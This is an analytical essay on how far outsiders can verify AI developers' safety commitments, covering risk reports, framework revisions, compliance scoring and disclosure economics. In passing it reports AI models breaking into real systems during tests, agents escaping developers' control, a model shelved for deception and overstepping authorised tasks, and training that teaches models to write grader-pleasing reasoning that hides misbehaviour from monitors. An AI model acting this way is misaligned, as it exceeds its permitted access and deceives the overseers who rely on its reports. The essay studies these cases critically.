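Outside researchers have checked one important self-assessment in some detail. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

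In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms then in force, but it made no redactions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company had left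 out of the public version.

The difference in reasons matters for the next model because good safeguards might still work on a more capable system, but the argument that a model is too weak to do much harm becomes less convincing with every improvement. Anthropic itself acknowledges in the report's limitations that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods is serious because a method that often misses high risk provides little evidence that risk is low. Suppose a company's method rates the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only about 58% confident that the risk is low after seeing a "low" rating. METR (2026) had raised a similar issue in March, when it disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly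 over how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was.

In November METR examined a more borderline judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and its public report in August stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

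METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report couldn't have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to that threshold. Nothing here shows that the estimate was dishonest, since a careful company can easily end up just below a threshold.

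METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the information its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so the public can't check it. Even full disclosure wouldn't settle how large the risk is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control. METR could therefore offer a better-informed opinion than the public's, but it had no agreed standard by which to overrule Anthropic.

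### Verdicts that cost the developer something

Developers do sometimes rule against themselves. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic used the same August report to raise its rating for the danger of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", because its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. The report also disclosed several lapses, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic's training had put pressure on the written reasoning that models produce before answering, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to its graders, making it less useful for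 catching bad behaviour.

A company that only wanted to look good would hardly have volunteered all this. But Anthropic decides whether to call such a lapse a breach or merely a mistake, and even an honest company can report only the problems it finds.

The hacking incidents show how hard such cases can be to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It reported all four cases itself, but it found the fourth because it was preparing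 for outside scrutiny.

How a company describes its own failures can change too. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, a claim it later walked back. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

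OpenAI's disclosures are harder to assess. According to the California Attorney General, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later, so it couldn't have judged before then whether the attack breached its promises.

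OpenAI's most expensive ruling against itself came just before the White House accord, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

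The decision came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. L in the earlier model had risen, so OpenAI might have decided differently a year before. Outsiders also don't know how far the AI model fell short, or how OpenAI would have ruled on one that narrowly failed.

### Scoring companies from public evidence

Researchers can judge a company's compliance from the evidence it has published instead of relying on the company's own verdict. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* did this for the 2023 commitments. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and left out leaks and news reports. Two researchers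 independently scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 items, or 83%. Anthropic got 80% and Google 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average was a little over 50%.

| Commitment or item | Result |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average; eleven companies scored zero |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
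| Sharing information with government | Two companies |
| Giving trust and safety teams real authority or resources | Two companies |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | No company |

The study also gives 23% for protecting model weights in one place, but the individual companies' scores fit 17%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies never promised to publish proof, except through their commitment to report on their models. Suppose half of all companies have a programme to detect insider threats, and 30% of those with one describe it publicly. A company that has published nothing then still has about a 41% chance of having a programme, down from 50%. If 90% of companies with a programme described it, the chance would be about 9%.

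So the same score means different things for different promises. A company has good reason to advertise a reward for reporting flaws, because nobody will claim a reward they haven't heard of, but it has some reason not to disclose its security measures. The eight zeros on rewards are therefore stronger evidence of broken promises than the eleven on security.

High scores can also overstate compliance. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies whose models didn't generate either passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers, not the companies, judged compliance, but all their evidence came from the companies' own documents, so a company that exaggerated its practices could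 earn points it didn't deserve.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry made a similar promise in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of good practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the early years, members reported their own progress, with no outside checks or explicit penalties for falling short.

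In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They could do this because federal law already required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

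Later research complicates this. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members. But in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a little extra pollution mostly harms other people and rarely gets noticed. If so, self-assessed AI promises should work better against failures that embarrass or disrupt the developer than against risks that fall mainly on other people.

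The AI industry has no equivalent of those emissions figures, which let King and Lenox look at what companies' plants released instead of relying on what the companies said about their own compliance. A similar study of safety frameworks would need facts that every developer had to report in the same form, such as the number of times its agents had escaped from a test.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when such promises do change behaviour. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the federal environmental regulator and committed to police themselves, in return for lower penalties. These plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor record or had made the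 commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Short and Toffel found that plants that reported their own violations later complied better and polluted less.

This is some reason to treat Anthropic's disclosures as a good sign, but the plants that reported themselves also had government inspectors who could visit at any time. AI developers have had far less of that kind of scrutiny. The finding about threats also raises doubts about the White House accord, which the companies signed a few months after the government shut down Anthropic's models. The comparison is loose, because nobody is known to have threatened the signatories with punishment if they refused. But if developers behave like those plants, the ones that signed mainly to stay on good terms with the government will be the least likely to comply, and each will be the first judge of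 its own compliance.

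## Discretionary wording and unannounced revision

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI had to defend its reading of one ambiguous phrase. A developer can avoid such arguments by writing a promise that no act would clearly break, or by changing the promise before the time comes to keep it.

### Promises that nothing would break

The simplest way to make a breach hard to detect is to use an undefined adjective. xAI's framework used to limit how often a model could lie on the MASK test to 50%, the rule that the company said didn't cover its coding model. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a procedure for deciding whether each risk is "acceptable". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, quotes both versions. Nobody can show that a model that lies 71.9% of the time breaches the new version, although it exceeds the old limit.

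Replacing "will" with "may" has a similar effect. Google DeepMind's framework once stated that the company's written argument for a model's safety "will be updated through red-teaming". Since version 3.0, in September 2025, the framework has said that such arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". If DeepMind never updates one, it can say that it saw no need.

Some clauses leave the decision to executives. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but the company's leaders can overrule it, so they can launch a model against its advice and still follow the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power. DeepMind used to name three councils that made its decisions and now refers to an "appropriate governance function". If one of those councils never discussed a model, an outsider who found out could no longer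 call this a breach.

Other clauses let a company relax a duty in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The requirement to acknowledge the adjustment is useful because it makes secretly relaxing safeguards on this ground a clear breach.

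The other conditions restrain OpenAI less. Suppose its safeguards hold out against skilled attackers for 100 hours and a rival's for 20. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they held out for only 25 hours and still be more protective than the rival, provided it judged the overall risk to be about the same. Another developer with a similar clause could then do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 assessment of twelve developers, warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry in this way without any company breaking a promise.

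There is a reasonable argument for such clauses when the danger is misuse. A terrorist who can get help from a rival's model has little need of OpenAI's, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would prevent little harm. The argument doesn't apply when the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, because a second dangerous model adds its own risk even if a rival has already released one.

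Finally, a developer can replace the promise itself, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Meta's 2025 framework labeled models that reached its high-risk threshold "Do not release", and in April 2026 Meta changed the label to "Deploy with mitigations". The substance changed less than the label. The old text already called for reducing the risk to a moderate level, and Meta still may not deploy such a model externally without strong evidence that its safeguards achieve this. But the old label gave outsiders something simple to look for, and now they have to judge evidence that Meta holds.

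### What OpenAI's framework strictly requires

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman credited the new version with a clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he found that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

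OpenAI could call a filter sufficient whether it stopped 90% of dangerous requests or 99.9%. On a strict reading, the company would clearly break this part of the framework only by releasing a High model with no safeguards, or with safeguards it had not first judged sufficient. Those are real constraints, but a company would have to be very careless to violate them.

The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks, so a very persuasive model no longer triggers any duty under that category. Under the earlier version, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that many problems of persuasion need a response from society but denies that this excuses OpenAI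 from tracking the ability.

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began rewriting the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A developer has most reason to soften a rule when a model is about to trigger it, because the burden of complying is then real. But OpenAI applied the existing rule. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first of its models to get that rating, and acknowledged that the model needed stronger safeguards.

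OpenAI has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. When publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond the law. Someone who accuses OpenAI of breaking its framework may therefore have to argue about which document the law enforces before arguing about what the words mean.

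### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured how common such wording is. Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

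Thresholds often depended on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and her colleagues often couldn't tell who made the final decision.

A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So much of what the typical framework lacks has already been accepted by some other company. This doesn't quite prove that one company could accept all of it, since a strict rule may be harder for other developers to follow than for the one that adopted it.

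The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis, they would score 39%, against a median of 17%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, although other industries worked out how to do both long ago. Uncertain science doesn't explain these scores, though it is a plausible excuse for vague risk thresholds, because nobody has yet written a very good one.

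The scores measure whether a commitment is written down, so a careful company with a short document scores badly. SaferAI staff helped write the standard behind the criteria. Stelling and her colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Six of the twelve developers have published new versions of their commitments since the assessment came out in December 2025, so half the scores apply to earlier versions.

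### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied those revisions. He collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its changes. Seven developers had at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, looking in the later version for a counterpart to each earlier commitment and then for new commitments. He classed the resulting 710 entries as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added.

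A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For example, changing "will" to "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not.

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's change log passed this test because it listed the change in the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

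Microsoft's log was less informative. The company used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. It recorded the change in its log as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers learn that the timing changed but not that the promised frequency was halved. Zhu called this a partial announcement.

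None of the twelve items in OpenAI's 2025 change log covers the change to its commitment on outside testing. The company had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but the new version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation.

Developers gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to identify 252 of the changes (64%) on the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as failures, and 118 (30%) on the lenient measure, which counts only changes with no mention at all. They gave the direction of 140 changes (36%) and only partly announced the remaining 134 (34%).

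| Revision | Material changes | Unidentified (strict) | Unidentified (lenient) | Share of altered commitments that weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
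| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so they have no rate and don't count towards the 64%. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as unidentified would raise the strict figure to about 71%.

Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy without mentioning that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. For five other revisions, it published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu checked one of these redlines in full and found that it showed all five material changes, including two that the company's prose summaries did not identify.

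Before 2026, Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of this in the change log.

Developers sometimes changed a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. In March 2025, however, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. As a result, two people could each quote version 1.1 correctly but disagree about which models it covered.

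### Which way the promises moved

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Leaving out any one developer keeps the share between 67% and 78%. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, but without those mixed cases the share is 70%.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Meta's revision added 57 commitments and altered only 24. If all the new commitments made the frameworks stricter, weakenings would be 48% of all material changes. That assumption is probably too generous, because a new clause can also give the developer more room. But the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks as a whole became 75% weaker, or even weaker on balance.

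When developers gave an account of a revision, they left 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings unidentified on the strict measure. Weakenings went unidentified more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If both were equally likely to go unidentified, seven or more of the eight revisions would show this difference by chance about 3.5% of the time. But some of these comparisons involve very few commitments. OpenAI's revision, for example, strengthened only two.

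On the lenient measure, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. So developers mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to leave out the direction when the change was a weakening. Leaving out the direction is much milder than hiding the change, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of its author. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Repeat runs led him to re-examine 249 entries. Most of the later corrections to the announcement labels changed "no mention" to "partial announcement", so the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30% and the strict one only from 67% to 64%.

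Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The scale's inventor requires at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial. All the AI coders were Anthropic products, and Anthropic's own revisions made up 42% of the changes used to calculate the 64%.

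The strict figure of roughly two-thirds is therefore a fairly reliable description of these documents, and the lenient figure is less reliable. Neither shows whether AI developers are unusually bad at this, because Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries.

### How DeepMind's threshold lost its number

One of DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, it covered only a model that had "been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

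Suppose AI progress ran at 10 points a year on some agreed scale from 2020 to 2024, then at 18 points in 2025 and 21 in 2026. Under the old wording, progress in 2026 was 2.1 times the 2020–2024 rate, so a critic could argue that a model responsible for it had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, DeepMind could compare 2026 with the 2020–2025 average, which gives a ratio of about 1.85, or with 2025 alone, which gives about 1.17. It could then decide whether the increase was substantial.

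Removing "can" from the definition may matter more than removing the number. A model able to double the pace of research could meet the old definition before anyone had used it for that. DeepMind now crosses the threshold only after research has accelerated, so the threshold no longer gives advance warning.

In DeepMind's defence, "e.g." made the 2x an example and not a limit, so the company could have argued that a different figure was right. The speed of AI progress is also very hard to measure. But Anthropic kept a doubling in its threshold, which gave METR a figure to check the company's judgement against. If Anthropic had written "substantially" instead, METR would have had much less basis for disputing that judgement.

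By contrast, DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1, published in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. By the strict measure, DeepMind identified none of the six weakenings in its account of the revision.

### Retreats that companies announced

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading developers had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The study was the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to 3 June. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, and that some cited competitors.

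Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that view. Mistral, which got a failing grade, complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights for others to adapt. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

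The word "quietly" is less accurate, since Anthropic explained at length why it had given up its promise to pause, Meta put its new rule for high-risk models in its change log, and OpenAI's log listed the clause on competitors. Attentive outsiders could hardly have missed these retreats. Zhu's findings suggest that the changes they did miss were mostly smaller, such as a less frequent review or a dropped list. An auditor who worked from the latest text would not know that the company had once promised more.

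### When vague terms work better

Albert Choi and George Triantis make a serious case for vague contract wording in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), a paper on company takeovers. Months can pass between signing and completion, so the buyer usually has the right to withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change". A numerical test, such as a 20% fall in earnings, can mislead because earnings can fall for harmless reasons, and a seller can prop them up for a few months while the business declines. A judge who applies the vague term later can consider everything that happened. The expense of a lawsuit also discourages the buyer from using a minor setback as an excuse to withdraw.

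The same reasoning could apply to AI safeguards. Suppose a precise rule requires a model to refuse a fixed list of dangerous requests. Because developers can train their models on the list, the test catches only 50% of developers with poor safeguards, and it wrongly fails 30% of those with good ones. Under a vague rule that safeguards be "adequate", a court that examined all the evidence might catch 80% and wrongly blame 20%. If a developer loses 20 from being blamed, as in the earlier model, compliance is worth (0.5 − 0.3) × 20 = 4 under the precise rule and (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 under the vague one. If compliance costs 6, the developer complies only under the vague rule.

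But this assumes that every case reaches the court. If only a quarter do, the vague rule makes compliance worth 3, and the developer is better off with poor safeguards. At least half the cases must reach the court for the vague rule to deter poor safeguards.

Most safety promises are far less likely to be tested in court than a takeover agreement. A buyer in a takeover has a contract, a lot of money at stake and the right to sue, while members of the public usually have no contract with the developer and rarely see evidence that would give them reason to complain. After a catastrophe, a judgment would also come too late to help most of the victims.

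California's law partly fills the gap, because the state can take a developer to court for violating its own framework and the court can demand internal records. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A $1 million fine is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so the deterrent would have to come mainly from damage to its reputation.

Choi and Triantis defend vague terms that a judge can apply, such as a requirement that safeguards be "adequate". Much of the wording in safety frameworks instead leaves the decision to the developer. If a framework requires an update only when the developer deems one necessary, a judge may be able to ask little more than whether the developer made that decision honestly.

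A developer can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes, whereas a seller can't change a signed takeover contract alone. California requires only that the developer publish a materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Zhu found no sign that this duty had made developers' accounts of their changes more complete. Developers failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. A developer that expects to fall short of "adequate" can therefore change the word first, and a court could then apply only the new wording to what the developer did next.

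## What outsiders can infer from an uncheckable promise

Outsiders can't safely conclude from an uncheckable promise that the developer plans to break it, even though a developer with such plans has good reason to word the promise so that nobody can detect the breach. Economists have studied this kind of inference since around 1980, mostly in markets where sellers know more than buyers. It is extremely reliable under ideal conditions, but AI developers don't operate under those conditions.

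### How silence becomes bad news

In a simple hypothetical case, five developers are scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on how well they keep their safety promises. Each developer knows its own score and can either prove it at no cost, for instance by letting in an auditor, or stay silent. Outsiders know only that there is one developer at each score. They value a silent developer at the average score of all the silent ones, and each developer wants the highest valuation it can get.

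If all five developers stay silent, outsiders value each of them at 3. Developers 4 and 5 can do better by proving their scores, so they do. The remaining three have an average of 2, so developer 3 now gains by proving its score too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so developer 2 does the same. This process, called unravelling, leaves only developer 1 silent, and outsiders correctly value it at 1.

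Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can withhold information about a product or describe it vaguely, but can't say anything false. He might say the product "meets or exceeds" a standard. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, assuming the least favourable thing the statement allows, in this case that the product only just meets the standard. The salesman gains nothing from being vague, so he discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

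A reader this sceptical would assume that OpenAI's promise to release a model only once risks are "sufficiently minimized" commits it only to the weakest safeguards those words could cover. But Milgrom's salesman describes an existing product and can't lie about it, whereas a developer promises future conduct and may break its word unnoticed. Making a promise that outsiders can't check is therefore the closest a developer comes to the salesman's silence, and it comes closest to disclosure by accepting a check.

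Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the information. Suppose a developer has ten test results and its readers will read only three. In a stable outcome of this game, the developer reports its best three, and readers assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. So even a very sceptical audience may never learn how bad the other seven are.

### Why unravelling stops

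Checks usually cost something. Suppose each of the five developers must pay 1.2 to prove its score. If all five start out silent, developer 5 can net 3.8 by proving its score, which is more than the average of 3 it would get by staying silent. The other four then average 2.5, so developer 4 also comes forward, netting 2.8. The remaining three average 2. Developer 3 would net only 1.8 by proving its score, so it stays silent and the process stops.

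Outsiders now value the worst developer and an average one equally, at 2. A developer's silence gives them reason to think less of it than they did at the start, but doesn't prove that it is the worst.

The same cost allows a second stable outcome. If outsiders expect only developers 1 and 2 to stay silent, they value silence at 1.5, and developer 3 prefers to pay for the proof and net 1.8. An average developer's choice therefore depends partly on what outsiders expect. It would probably accept a strict audit if most developers did, but while few do, refusing does it little harm.

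An AI developer that tries to prove it kept a promise must spend staff time and risk leaks and false alarms. In the earlier incentive model, false alarms alone lowered the honest developer's payoff by 3.

The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also stops if outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are many developers at each score, proof is free again, and half of the developers have never run the tests that would reveal their score. Outsiders then value a silent developer at about 2.6, because it may be untested, so developers that know their score is 1 or 2 can benefit from staying silent. If 90% of developers had results, outsiders would value a silent developer at only about 1.7, and those with a score of 2 would disclose it.

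Milgrom rules this problem out by assuming that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside an AI company can verify that. Sometimes there may be nothing to report. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so outsiders could infer little from the lack of a score. A developer that fears a test's result can also skip the test and then truthfully say that it has no result.

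Finally, some of the audience may be too trusting. Suppose half of it assumes any silent developer is average, whatever the others have done, and the other half reasons correctly. If developers 1 and 2 stay silent, the audience values each at 2.25 on average, so developer 2 has no reason to disclose even when proof is free.

### Experiments on silence

Many people are this trusting, at least in the laboratory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Those who withheld more tended to expect less suspicion from receivers, and on average senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

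In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) added vague language to a game of this kind. They had 158 people in Munich play 15 rounds, with a new random partner each time. The sender saw a number from 0 to 5, and the receiver had to guess it. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. One group of senders could only state the exact number or say nothing. The other group could also give any range that included the number.

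The best range for a sender runs from the true number to the top of the scale. A sender with a 2 can truthfully say "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated receiver will guess 2, because a sender with a 3 would have started at 3, but a naive receiver will guess the midpoint, 3.5. Most senders worked this out. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could be vague and 51.5% of the time when they had to be exact, so requiring exact statements made messages clearer but less frequent.

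Receivers also guessed too high when senders who had to be exact said nothing. Their average guess was about 1.65, and the true average was 1.25.

Requiring exact statements helped some receivers but not others. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive, based on how often each one guessed the midpoint. When senders had to be exact, naive receivers' guesses were about a quarter of a point closer to the truth. Sophisticated receivers' guesses were slightly less accurate, but the difference was small and may have been due to chance.

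Across all receivers, the benefit of exactness was also too small to distinguish from chance. It became clear only when the researchers excluded the 30% of rounds in which senders had played badly, for instance by hiding a 5. They argue that professionals with more at stake would make fewer such mistakes. That is plausible for companies with lawyers and communications staff, but the researchers excluded those rounds after seeing the results, so this result deserves less weight than the finding about naive receivers.

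Receivers improved with practice. When senders could be vague, the average guess fell from 32% of the way up the possible range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, which was still too high. Receivers could learn because they saw the true number after every round. Investors get similar feedback from quarterly results. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes a study of more than 60,000 American earnings calls, in which investors reacted more negatively to managers who made many hypothetical statements about the future, but saw through the tactic only gradually. People who read an uncheckable safety promise get almost no feedback, so they have little chance to learn.

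The vague messages in Munich were also easier to interpret than those in safety frameworks. A sceptic who reads "between 2 and 5" can assume 2, but "adequate safeguards" has no agreed minimum, so even an expert who assumes the worst can't tell how bad that is.

### When people can't be vague

Requiring exact language could also lead people to lie. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, had 96 people play 21 rounds of a game about a joint project whose value was low, medium or high. In each pair, only the leader knew the value. The follower saw whether the leader contributed and then decided whether to do the same.

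When the value was middling, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. But a follower earned 100 by not contributing when the leader did. A leader who admitted that the value was middling therefore gave the follower a reason not to contribute.

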